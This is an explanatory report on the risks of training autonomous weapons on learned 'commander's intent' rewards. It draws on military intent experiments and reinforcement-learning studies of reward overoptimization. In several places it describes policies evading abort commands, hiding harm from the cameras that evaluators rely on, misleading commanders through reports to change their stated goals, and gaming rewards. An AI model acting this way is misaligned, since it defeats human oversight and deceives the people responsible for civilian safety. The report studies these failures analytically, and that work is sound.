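# Overoptimization of learned end-state rewards in autonomous weapon training

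## Rewarding a weapon for the commander's end state: the idea and its terms

In reinforcement learning, software acts, usually in a simulator, and a formula turns what happened into a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the software so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The result is a policy, the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. For a drone, the observations might be camera images and positions, and the actions might be turning, changing speed and firing a weapon.

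Training pushes the policy toward anything that raises the reward, whether or not the people who chose the reward formula intended it. There are two broad ways to choose a weapon's reward. A task reward scores the policy on completing a specified task, such as destroying a target, using a formula that an engineer writes by hand. An end-state reward scores the policy on bringing about the situation the commander ultimately wants, as estimated by a second piece of software that has learned the commander's aims from human judgements. Rewarding the end state seems like a clear improvement, since commanders seldom want targets destroyed for their own sake. However, policies have often scored well without doing what anyone wanted, and it is an open question whether a learned reward prevents this or only makes the policy's objective vaguer.

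The choice matters more as weapons act with less human contact. In March 2026, Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* described the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that can finish an attack by itself once a human has selected the target. In June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* reported that AI-guided drones there were increasingly choosing their own targets when Russian jamming cut off human control. If such a drone runs on a learned policy, only that policy can make it act on the commander's wishes once the link is lost.

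### A task reward from an air-combat simulation

Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for dogfights between teams of aircraft in a two-dimensional simulation. The study is not a weapon programme, but it sets out its rewards in full. Low-level policies, one for fighting and one for escaping, control the flying and shooting. A higher-level "commander policy", also software, directs each aircraft either to escape or to attack one of the two nearest opponents.

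| Event | Commander policy | Fight policy |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent destroyed | +1 | +1 to +2 |
| Own aircraft destroyed | −1 | −2 |
| Aircraft leaves the area | −2 | −5 |
| Friendly aircraft destroyed | no term | −2 |

The commander policy also gets small terms of plus or minus 0.1 that encourage it to attack from good positions and escape from bad ones. Its reward has no penalty for friendly kills, though the lower-level fight policy's reward does. Selmonaj and colleagues tried a stricter version for the fight policy that penalized the aircraft that was hit as well as the one that fired. Friendly fire fell, but more battles ended in draws, so they kept the original reward, arguing that "accepting the risk of friendly fire can still enhance combat performance". That is sensible if performance means wins, but a human commander might well accept fewer wins for fewer friendly losses, and the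 reward doesn't capture that preference.

Even a short formula like this one is easy to get wrong. The bonus in the fight policy's kill reward is supposed to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but the printed formula gives a larger bonus for a kill the more ammunition the aircraft has already used, which may be a misprint. The escape policy is a clearer case. In one trial it received a reward of 0.1 for every time step spent more than 13 km from its opponents at over 600 knots, on the reasoning that fast, distant aircraft are hard to catch. Defeats went up, and the faster aircraft flew out of the permitted area more often. The bonuses could also add up to more than the penalty for being destroyed. The version that worked best used only penalties.

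### What an abort costs

An abort is a human instruction to stop or recall an engagement already under way. The air-combat rewards contain no term for one. Suppose an engineer added aborts to the simulation without changing the rewards. An aircraft that obeyed an abort would score zero from then on, because it would get no kill. One that carried on would gain a point if it destroyed its opponent and lose a point if its opponent destroyed it. If the aircraft is more likely to win than lose, carrying on has the higher expected reward, so training will strengthen any behaviour that makes an abort less likely to arrive or take effect. Training will instead favour behaviour that gets the engagement aborted if the aircraft is more likely to lose.

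A weapon can learn to evade an abort without anyone programming it to. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, lists this problem among the standard ways a reward can go wrong: a trained system typically has an incentive either to switch itself off or to prevent others from doing so. Training can strengthen evasion only if some action open to the policy affects whether the abort gets through. An engineer can add a penalty for ignoring aborts, but it covers only the kind of evasion the engineer thought of.

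In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone simulation that never took place. In his story, according to PolitiFact, the drone attacked its operator for giving "no-go" decisions and, after being trained not to, destroyed the operator's communication tower. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment".

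### What a commander asks for

Armies faced a version of this problem long before they trained software. A subordinate who knows only the task will continue it after it has stopped making sense. Armies address this with the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, written to guide subordinates when the plan fails. The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants in place when the operation is over.

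American military writing treats the two together. The US Army's *The Operations Process* (2022) has commanders visualise a desired end state, then describe it to their staffs and subordinates well enough for them to plan. An older US Army manual explains that orders should focus on the purpose of an operation rather than on how to perform each task, so that subordinates can use their initiative within the intent. The Marine Corps Association's article *Commander's Intent*, which is advice rather than doctrine, recommends stating the purpose, method and end state in that order, and warns that an intent several pages long hides the purpose it was meant to convey.

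The wording of a task specifies more than the wording of an end state. The US Army's *Operational Terms*, a manual for commanders and staffs to use as a dictionary, defines task verbs. To "clear" an area, for example, is to eliminate all enemy forces within it. An engineer could turn that definition into a formula fairly easily. But much of an end state's meaning comes from the commander who wrote it and the situation at the time.

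Suppose armed drones guard a road on a night when a convoy has to use it. The commander's stated end state is "convoy through by 0600, road open, townspeople unharmed". A task reward that gives a point for each attacker destroyed scores a night without attacks at zero, although the commander would like that night best. It gives a high score to a night of heavy fighting beside the town. If people wander onto the road and a human calls off an engagement, the abort lowers the score, even though it was right by the commander's own standard.

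### Fitting an intent model

To reward the end state instead, the trainers need an intent model, which is trained on human judgements to score how well an outcome or action serves the commander's intent. The usual method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In that study, human judges watched two short clips of the software's behaviour and picked the better one, because in some settings people found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores, and the comparisons were as useful for learning.

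For the convoy, officers would look at two simulated nights, A and B, and choose the one that better served the intent. Write $R(A)$ for the model's total score for night A, summed over every step of the night. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a predicted choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that an officer prefers A. It is 50% if the two scores are equal, about 73% if A is one point ahead, and about 95% if A is three points ahead. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

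At the start the scores are close to arbitrary. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to match its predicted probabilities to the officers' choices as closely as possible, by minimizing the sum, over all the pairs, of $-\log P(\text{the choice the officer made})$. A confident wrong prediction adds far more to this sum than a less confident one. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

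The fitted score then becomes the reward, and the policy trains on it as it would on any other reward. In their set-up, the policy kept practising while judges compared pairs of its latest clips and the model was refitted to all the answers collected so far. With between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, the policy learned most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula.

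*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a close civilian counterpart to an intent model, applying the same formula to self-driving vehicles. Judges compare two stretches of driving and mark the one whose actions were more ethically appropriate. Searches have found no publicly documented weapons programme that trains on a learned end-state reward. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a secret programme would leave no public trace. Without a public programme to study, evidence on how such a reward would behave has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from officers, robots and language models.

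The formula uses only the difference between two scores, which matters for a weapon. Adding a hundred points to every night's score changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero, and the model can rank nights without implying that any of them was acceptable. An obeyed abort, which earned exactly zero under the air-combat reward, now gets whatever score the comparisons imply. If the officers never compared a night that ended in an abort with one that did not, that score is an extrapolation.

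The other difference is scale. The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one or two seconds, and judges took three to five seconds to answer. A convoy night lasts hours, and harm in the town may come to light days later. Officers judging from a recording will sometimes pick the wrong night because they lack facts, in addition to the errors people make in reading one another's intent.

### The case for learned objectives

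The argument for learning the reward starts from the fact that people can often recognise what they want without being able to specify it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Any simple formula over its sensor readings will leave something out, and the robot will learn to exploit the omission. They connect this problem to wider concerns about software whose objectives differ from human values, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others.

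Leike and colleagues turn the point into a programme called reward modelling, which rests on two assumptions. The first is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". Most humans manage to learn what others want, they reason, and machine learning has done well with fuzzy concepts, such as whether a picture shows a cat, when it has enough labelled examples. Some intentions may have no precise formula, in which case learning is the only way to get them into a reward. The second assumption is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", as when a spectator who cannot play a game can still tell who won. If so, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves.

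The programme is also meant to preserve reinforcement learning's ability to find strategies that people would not. The paper's example is Move 37, which turned a game of Go in favour of the program AlphaGo. No human would have recommended the move, and copying human play would never have produced it. A hand-written reward allows such inventions, but it also allows a system to score well by exploiting a bug in the simulator. A reward that captured the user's intentions would give the invention a high score and the exploit a low one.

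Leike and colleagues hope this approach can also handle the abort problem. People understand and dislike shutdown evasion and needless damage, so a model trained on their judgements should learn to penalise both. On the convoy road, officers who saw a drone dodge an abort would prefer the other night, and the drone would start to lose points for dodging even though nobody had written a rule against it. Leike and colleagues support this with a small existence argument. If at least one course of behaviour avoids all such problems, then a reward given only for behaviour that avoids them would train a well-behaved policy. The argument is correct, but it shows only that the right reward exists. As they go on to say, it doesn't settle whether a model can represent that reward and learn it from a practical number of judgements.

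The second assumption seems to hold for part of the convoy commander's sentence. Anyone with a clock can check whether the convoy was through by 0600, but to learn whether the townspeople are unharmed, someone has to go into the town and ask, which may be harder than guarding the road was. The paper also leaves out whose preferences the system should follow and when it should disobey. That is reasonable in a technical agenda, but for a weapon those are questions of law and command that somebody has to settle before the officers start comparing nights.

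Still, rewarding the end state has an obvious appeal to a military audience. A top US special operations officer, quoted by Semafor, wants troops to be careful that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", which a list of destroyed targets doesn't measure.

### Goodhart's law and three ways to fail

The objection is that the intent model's score is an estimate of the commander's judgement and can differ from it. In this report, the true score is the score the commander would give with full knowledge of what happened and why. Nobody can train on this score, because nobody has that knowledge for every simulated night. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how trained models exploit their rewards, calls the difference between a true objective and its stand-in a "proxy gap" and connects it with Goodhart's law: "when a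 measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

For a learned reward, the law has a fairly specific mechanism. Early in training, the policy behaves much like the examples that the judges compared, so the reward and the true score tend to rise together. Further training moves the policy toward behaviour that the judges seldom or never saw, where the reward model makes more mistakes, scoring some behaviour too high and some too low. Training reinforces whatever scores high, so it favours the behaviour that the model overrates. A model that is right on average can therefore be badly wrong about the behaviour that the policy ends up with.

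Overoptimization is training past the point where a rising reward stops improving the true score and begins to lower it. How far training has moved the policy from its starting point is the optimization pressure, and the usual measure of it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]$$

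Here $\pi$ is the trained policy's probability for an action, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy's probability for the same action, and the average is over the actions the trained policy takes. The divergence is zero if training has not changed the policy. If the trained policy always does something that the starting policy did one time in a hundred, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. Developers of language models commonly subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, as Wang and colleagues describe, to penalize the policy for moving far from the starting policy.

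Leike and colleagues reproduce an early demonstration from Atari games in which the experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The model's score kept climbing while the real game score plummeted. Later experiments on language models trace this pattern in much more detail. Leike and colleagues call this kind of gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". Their answer is to have people keep judging the policy's newest behaviour during training, so that they can spot an exploit and correct the model. Learned rewards have worked in Atari games and simulated motor control. A weapon developer could use the same method in a simulator for as long as officers were available to judge, but it would correct only the exploits that the officers could see in what they were shown.

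The convoy example runs into difficulty here because a policy can exploit errors in the intent model that its judges share. Suppose the officers compare nights using the drones' own recordings. If no camera caught an injury, the officers judge the night as if the injury had not happened, and the model learns to score it the same way. Wang and colleagues call the general problem compression, meaning that the evaluator gives the same score to behaviours that differ in ways people care about. Training can then favour nights on which the cameras point away from the town, so the reward rises although the townspeople are no safer. The officers could not correct this by making more comparisons of the same recordings.

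A policy can also take the convenient reading, or possible meaning, of an ambiguous order. "Road open" might mean passable at 0600, or open to the town's own traffic for the rest of the day. The commander may have meant the longer period without thinking to write it down. If the officers' choices don't show which meaning was intended, a policy trained on them can earn the full reward by satisfying the easier one, without disobeying the order as worded.

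The policy can also steer, which means influencing the commander's stated intent so that it is easier to satisfy. Steering requires that the drones' reports reach the commander, that the commander revises the end state in response, and that the reward follows the revised version. Under those conditions, training favours reports that make the road look worse than it is, because they may lead the commander to settle for "convoy through by noon". Leike and colleagues would class this as tampering, meaning interference with the process that produces the reward, including the human feedback behind it. They expect tampering to need different remedies from gaming, ones that protect the feedback rather than make the model more accurate. Even an intent model that scored the noon deadline without error would still reward the policy for having brought that deadline about.

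## How well officers and software read a commander's intent

Trainers fit an intent model to officers' judgements, so its accuracy depends on how well officers can tell what another officer wants. Officers often get this wrong, even when they serve in the same battalion and have the written intent in front of them.

Holder (2017) recounts a field experiment on commander's intent in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on robots that take spoken orders. Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, ran the experiment with four active-duty units: two tank battalions, one mechanised infantry battalion and one cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and spent a week with his staff writing a battalion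 order from it, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders under him then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to him. They thought they were practising writing orders and did not know the experiment was about intent.

An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something blocked the companies from completing their assigned mission, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the companies had easily completed the mission and had to decide what to do next. The written intent contained enough information to guide both decisions. A drone that has lost its link could face either situation.

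Each battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to respond to two reports. The company commanders read the same reports and said what they would do, and the battalion commander judged whether their answers matched his. Sixteen company commanders each responded to both reports, which gave 32 episodes.

| Battalion commander's verdict | What lay behind it | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
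| Match | The decisions matched | 11 |
| Match | The decisions matched by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the situation | 3 |
| Match | The decisions were substantially different | 3 |
| No match | | 15 |

The battalion commanders approved 17 of 32 responses (53%), but only 11 (34%) were real matches. In the three episodes where the decisions differed, the battalion commanders approved because they felt the subordinate was thinking along the right lines.

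The sample is small. If the 32 episodes were independent, a standard 95% interval around the 34% would run from about 20% to 52%. But each company commander supplied two episodes and each battalion commander judged eight, so the episodes weren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger. The measure was also strict, because an intent statement is supposed to leave room for more than one solution. A company commander who chose differently from his superior may still have served the intent, but nobody played out the battles to check.

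### What the approvals would teach a model

If a trainer used the 17 approvals as training data, three of them (18%) would be for decisions the commander himself would not have made, and three more would be for the right decision made for the wrong reason. About a third of the approvals would not mean what the trainer assumed, although with 17 cases the true share could be much lower or higher.

The 10% allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for mistaken judges assumes that the mistakes are random. If $p$ is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for choosing night A, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of random answers, the chance that the judge picks A becomes

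$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, a 95% preference shows up as 90.5%. The better night still wins most of the comparisons, so with enough of them we can tell which night is better. But the three mistaken approvals do not look random, because in each one a commander gave credit for thinking that seemed sound. A model fitted to such approvals would learn this leniency as part of the intent, and more approvals from the same commanders would make it learn the leniency more precisely.

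The coincidental matches cause a different problem. Suppose a drone on the convoy road holds its fire because it fails to detect a group of people, who turn out to be from the town. An officer who watches the recording approves, just as he would if the drone had detected the group and recognised who they were. The reward reinforces the failure to detect along with the restraint, and on another night the undetected group may be attackers. The officer's approval alone does not reveal this particular mistake, but a record of the drone's detections would if the officers had it and looked at it.

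The commander will seldom have time to compare thousands of simulated nights, so other officers will have to do it for him. The company commanders' results give some idea of how well those officers might do. Counting the three coincidences as well as the 11 real matches, the company commanders made the decision their superior wanted in 14 of 32 episodes. This figure can't be converted into an error rate for comparisons, because the company commanders had to come up with an action themselves, whereas a judge comparing two nights would pick the better one half the time by guessing.

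In the experiment, company commanders who had served longer under their superiors were no better at standing in for them. Their time under those superiors ranged from one week to 21 months. Those who matched their superiors had generally begun by working out where friendly and enemy forces were, and they referred to the intent statement, which the others mostly ignored. Some of the others stuck to their assigned mission after an event elsewhere on the battlefield had put the larger aim at risk, as a policy trained on a task reward would. In some cases a company commander and the superior disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant.

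### What the written statement leaves out

Intent statements are also inconsistent source material. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of them, ranging from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. According to Holder, many did not follow the Army's guidance on content and structure.

One brigade commander at the National Training Center in California, who took pride in his clear intent statements, wrote one that mostly told each unit where to go and what to attack. On a literal reading, a subordinate who failed any of these tasks would have failed the intent. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify a mission, he answered in a few words, naming the one thing that had to go right for another unit to get through. An intent model fitted to the written statement would have learned to reward the listed tasks rather than their purpose.

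Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, tested a way to measure such misreadings. Participants in a simulated law-enforcement task ranked possible courses of action. The researchers measured how closely the participants' interpretations agreed with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put the options in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. These rankings are close to the data that an intent model needs, because a ranking of five options contains ten pairwise comparisons. The researchers also compared intent statements that named the leader's preferred courses of action with statements that gave the priorities for choosing between them, such as how much weight to put on risk and cost. Holder reports that people understood the leader better and adapted better when they had the priorities.

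For the convoy, this suggests that the commander should say how much delay she would accept to avoid harming one person in the town. Her end state lists three conditions but doesn't rank them. Officers comparing a late convoy with an injured resident will have to decide for themselves which matters more, and they may disagree.

Even a carefully written statement omits much of what the commander has in mind. In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) distinguish explicit intent, which is what the commander writes, from implicit intent, which is the expectations, limits and goals behind it. They point out that two commanders could issue the same statement and mean very different things by it. Subordinates usually learn the implicit part on the job, by making mistakes.

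Orvis and colleagues tried to speed this up. They gave 166 soldiers in 49 teams a folding card that guided the leader through "what if" questions about an invented scenario. The leader was supposed to ask for each subordinate's answer and the reasoning behind it. After 45 to 75 minutes of discussion, subordinates' answers on a questionnaire matched their leader's more closely than before. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from answering the questionnaire twice or from talking for an hour about anything. Many of the leaders were captains whom the researchers had picked at random minutes earlier. Still, the pointed questions seem to have helped somewhat, which fits with the battalion experiment, where time spent together made no visible difference.

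An intent model fitted to comparisons is trained on the commander's choices but not the reasons for them. Trainers could collect the reasons too, for instance by having the commander reason aloud about a hard night while an officer records it. That would expose some cases where the model matches the commander's choices by coincidence, but each judgement would take far longer than choosing between two clips.

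### Software that reads an intent statement

Software can also work from the commander's own words. *How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built at the Dutch research organisation TNO for planning software that tries out many courses of action in a simulated war game. To compare them, the software needs a description of what the commander wants. Somebody currently has to program this in by hand, which takes time that planners may not have. The tool extracts the relevant information from a freely written intent by analysing its language and grammar. It then shows the commander the result, partly in visual form, and turns it into a measure of effectiveness, a quantity that a computer can calculate for each simulated outcome.

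Armies call the second step a back brief, in which a subordinate explains the order to the superior, who corrects any misunderstanding. Schadd and colleagues proposed a quantitative metric for how well the tool interprets an intent, and they showed its results to platoon commanders of the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade. The commanders were pleasantly surprised by how well the tool interpreted intent and appreciated the chance to check it. Their reaction is an encouraging sign that officers would use such a tool, but it provides little evidence of how often the tool's measure would rank two outcomes as the commander would.

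A back brief would catch a wrong deadline or a missing condition. However, the company commanders in the battalion experiment had also briefed their orders back, and the mismatches still appeared once the situation changed. A commander can agree with a plan without knowing what the planner would do if it failed. A back brief for a weapon would be more useful if it included a few failed plans and showed how the tool would score possible responses to each.

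Schadd and colleagues call their measure a first step toward connecting command intent with machine learning. It could serve as a training reward, though it differs from the end-state reward of an intent model. The tool derives the measure from the text, so anything the commander left unwritten has to come from another source.

In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, US Army researchers (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) set out a research agenda in which headquarters staff would train software for this kind of planning through instructions, demonstrations, ratings and comparisons of outcomes. They list as open problems how to infer people's intentions for long, complicated plans from such feedback and what to do when the feedback conflicts. They note that most existing methods learn from one person or treat several people as if they were one. If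 half the officers judging convoy nights put the deadline first and half put the town first, a single fitted score will fall somewhere between the two and may represent nobody's intent.

### Agents that follow commands

Engineers can avoid these difficulties by keeping orders simple enough to check with a formula. Researchers at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, the Dutch Faculty of Military Sciences and Tilburg University did this in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026). They used MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which each side gathers resources, builds barracks and trains soldiers. One program issues commands from a list of 16, such as producing heavy soldiers or taking the offensive, and a learned policy moves the units.

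Each command has a written test of success, usually with a deadline. The policy receives an adherence reward of 12 for success, −8 for running out of time and −6 for an explicit violation. Four commands have different success rewards: 4 for adding a worker, 24 for having two barracks, and 6 each for defending and flanking. Shaping terms add small rewards for apparent progress. Under the offensive command, for example, the policy receives a small reward at each moment based on the share of its soldiers in attacking positions. The policy also receives a separate game reward for winning and for actions such as harvesting and attacking.

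Hand-written reward values can create incentives that are easy to overlook. The penalty for a timeout is two points larger than the penalty for a violation, so a policy about to miss the deadline for adding a worker could do better, on the adherence reward alone, by building a forbidden second barracks. This incentive exists in theory, and the game reward and later commands may outweigh it. Leenders and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, writing of the shaping terms that "we do not assume that they preserve the optimal policy". In other words, the behaviour that earns the most shaped reward may not win the most games or fulfil the most commands.

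The success rates showed a more striking problem. Training put more weight on a command whenever its success rate fell below 80%, and by the end all 16 commands had success rates between 75% and 100%. To check whether the commands made any difference, Leenders and colleagues then froze the policy, brought games to the same middle stage, and gave the policy either a standard set of commands or a set that differed in one command. The test covered 134 games against three opponents.

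| Command | Success rate in training | What they measured | Standard commands | With this command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add workers | 82% | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| Heavy soldiers | 75% | Heavy share of new soldiers | 0% | 100% |
| Take the offensive | 79% | Army's position (0 = own base, 1 = enemy base) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| Harass with workers | 79% | Workers in the enemy's half | 10.9% | 8.8% |

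Ordering an offensive did not move the army forward, and ordering harassment did not send workers forward, although both commands had been scored as successful 79% of the time. Leenders and colleagues give several reasons for this mismatch. The offensive command could be issued only once an army existed, and by then its test was often easy to pass. In constructed mid-game positions, the policy passed that test in all eight trials, but its army advanced just as far when given a different command. The policy often passed the harassment test by doing what it would have done anyway. The command-issuing software also rarely chose commands that had no effect, because they brought no advantage, so there was little data to reveal the problem.

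As with the coincidental matches in the battalion experiment, the observed behaviour agrees with the order but was not caused by it. Leenders and colleagues recommend measuring obedience by comparing what the policy does under two commands in the same situation, and this check would also suit a weapon. If a drone guards the road the same way whether the commander's intent puts the deadline or the townspeople first, its high score shows only that its usual behaviour happened to be acceptable on the nights the officers judged.

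The game also shows that obeying an order accurately can defeat its purpose. Against one opponent, the policy won all eight games when ordered to build light soldiers and lost all eight when ordered to build heavy ones. It did build the heavy soldiers, so a commander who had given only that order could not have faulted its adherence. The experiment used one training run for the whole system, so another run might produce a different list of ineffective commands.

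### High rewards without any enemy destroyed

A US Army planning project gives a plainer example of what a task reward can miss. In *AGAMOTTO* (2026), Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute describes a prototype that would let the leader of a small unit simulate a plan and have software suggest a better one. The prototype is not a weapon, but it trains simulated soldiers on a real tactical task, "attack to destroy". A squad of about ten has to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a digital copy of a training village.

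The reward is 5 for destroying the enemy squad and −5 for losing the friendly one, with 0.45 for each enemy killed and −0.50 for each friendly death. The friendly squad also earns 0.002 for each decision that brings it closer to the enemy and loses 0.0008 for each that takes it farther away. Corbett trained five variants.

| Variant | Average reward | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
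|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No squad rewards | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three variants with the highest rewards killed nobody. The only variant that killed any enemies had a much lower average reward, although the figure isn't directly comparable because Corbett had removed the rewards for destroying or losing a squad.

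If no one dies on either side, the only positive reward left in the table is for getting closer to the enemy. An episode can last 5,000 steps, so approaching at every step would earn 10 points, compared with 9.5 for destroying ten enemies and finishing the episode. A squad can't approach forever, but it still gains 0.0012 points by stepping forward and then back. Training also discounted rewards by 1% per step, so the 5 points for a victory 500 steps away are worth about 0.03 at the moment of decision.

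Corbett thinks training settled too early on a locally good path and never found the better ones. This is compatible with the arithmetic, since a steady reward for approaching gives training a locally good path to settle on. He concludes that reinforcement learning alone is probably insufficient for this job in the few hours a small unit has.

He proposes using the leader's own plan as an example to learn from, which he has not yet tested. One method trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the leader's planned actions from the policy's. If $D$ is the discriminator's estimate that an action came from the leader, the policy receives the reward

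$$r = -\log(1 - D)$$

An action that the discriminator rates at 50% receives a reward of about 0.7, and one rated at 90% receives about 2.3. This learned reward measures resemblance to a plan. Corbett notes that the policy can learn to behave like the expert without anyone recovering the expert's reward function. That may be enough for copying a plan that works, but once the plan fails, the policy has no record of what the leader was trying to achieve.

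### Why the same judgements fit several intents

Comparing outcomes reveals more about a commander's purpose than one example plan does, but it still cannot single out one intent. For the convoy road, two possible intent models both give 2 points if the convoy gets through. The harm model subtracts 3 if anyone in the town is harmed, while the firing model subtracts 3 if the drones fire near the town. If, on every night in the training set, people in the town were harmed when the drones fired near it and at no other time, both models would give each night the same score, and comparing those nights could not show which model matches the commander's intent.

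| Night | Convoy through | Drones fired near town | Townspeople harmed | Harm model | Firing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | 2 | 2 |
| B | yes | yes | yes | −1 | −1 |
| C | no | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| D, not in training set | yes | no | yes | −1 | 2 |
| E, not in training set | yes | yes | no | 2 | −1 |

Both models predict a 95% chance that an officer prefers night A to night B, an 88% chance for A over C and a 73% chance for C over B, so they fit the officers' answers equally well. More comparisons of nights like these would not distinguish the models, however honest and attentive the officers were.

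On night D, attackers move through the town and hurt people there while the drones hold their fire. The harm model scores this night as low as B, and the firing model scores it as high as A. Training on the firing model doesn't reward a policy for preventing such a night, and will favour letting attackers through the town if that makes the convoy easier to protect. On night E, the firing model makes the opposite error by penalising a shot that stopped an attacker and hurt nobody.

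Some of this ambiguity is harmless. The scores have no natural zero, but shifting them all by the same amount doesn't change which behaviour scores best, provided every night is the same length. The officers' comparisons also can't be used to tell at which step the drones earned a point, because moving it from dawn to midnight leaves the night's total unchanged. This doesn't matter if training also counts whole-night totals, but if training discounts later steps, as Corbett's did, the timing can change which behaviour scores best.

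Approve-or-reject verdicts narrow down the score even less than comparisons do. In the battalion experiment, any score that ranks all 17 approved decisions above all 15 rejected ones fits the verdicts perfectly. Comparisons also indicate how much better one night is than another, because officers should disagree more often when two nights are nearly equal.

Two commanders with the same written intent but different implicit intents fit the same pattern. One may want the townspeople safe for their own sake, while the other mainly wants her drones not to cause an incident. They would choose alike on A, B and C, and only a night like D would show which commander the officers were working for. Trainers can tell the two models apart by asking the officers about such a night. A simulator makes this easy for any difference that someone has thought of, and trainers can look for more by fitting several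 models to the same answers and searching for nights that the models score differently.

More of the same judgements would not remove this ambiguity. How many judgements a given amount of training needs is a separate question, which experiments on language models have begun to answer. The policy can exploit the ambiguity without understanding the order. Under the firing model, ordinary trial and error is enough to find night D, because the reward is as high there as on night A. A capable language model may also recognise two readings and choose between them deliberately.

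## Language-model experiments on optimizing a learned reward too far

An experimenter needs the true score throughout training to find the point where more training starts to do harm, but asking people for it at every stage would be slow and expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had a large language model provide the scores instead.

Gao and colleagues treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers to written requests, they marked the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for checking. They then optimized a language model against a small model's score and recorded the gold score without using it in training.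 In the convoy example, the gold model corresponds to the commander and the small model to the intent model.

Gold scores show where a small model's scores differ from its judge's, but they can't show where the judges' choices differ from what the judges want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their design. If officers were the judges, noise and leniency in their choices would add to every error measured this way.

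### Two curves that rise and fall

The experiment used two ways of optimizing. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one that the small model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

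$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Both curves start from a score of zero. The coefficient $a$ reflects how fast the true score improves early on, and $b$ reflects how much the reward model's errors lower it later. Both coefficients depend on the method and the models.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from selections among up to 1,000 answers. They then tested it on selections among up to 60,000, which raises the KL divergence from about 6 to about 10, and it predicted the new scores accurately. The reinforcement-learning formula is a rougher approximation. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't be right at the very start of training, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

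Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ in the reinforcement-learning formula, values invented for illustration. The slope of the curve is $a - b - b \log d$, which is zero when $\log d = 1.5$, so the true score peaks near $d = 4.5$.

| $d$ | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 16 | 256 | −1.7 |

At $d = 12.2$ the policy's score is back to where it was before training, and beyond that it is lower. Between $d = 3$ and $d = 6$ the score stays within about 0.1 of its peak, so stopping somewhat early or late loses little.

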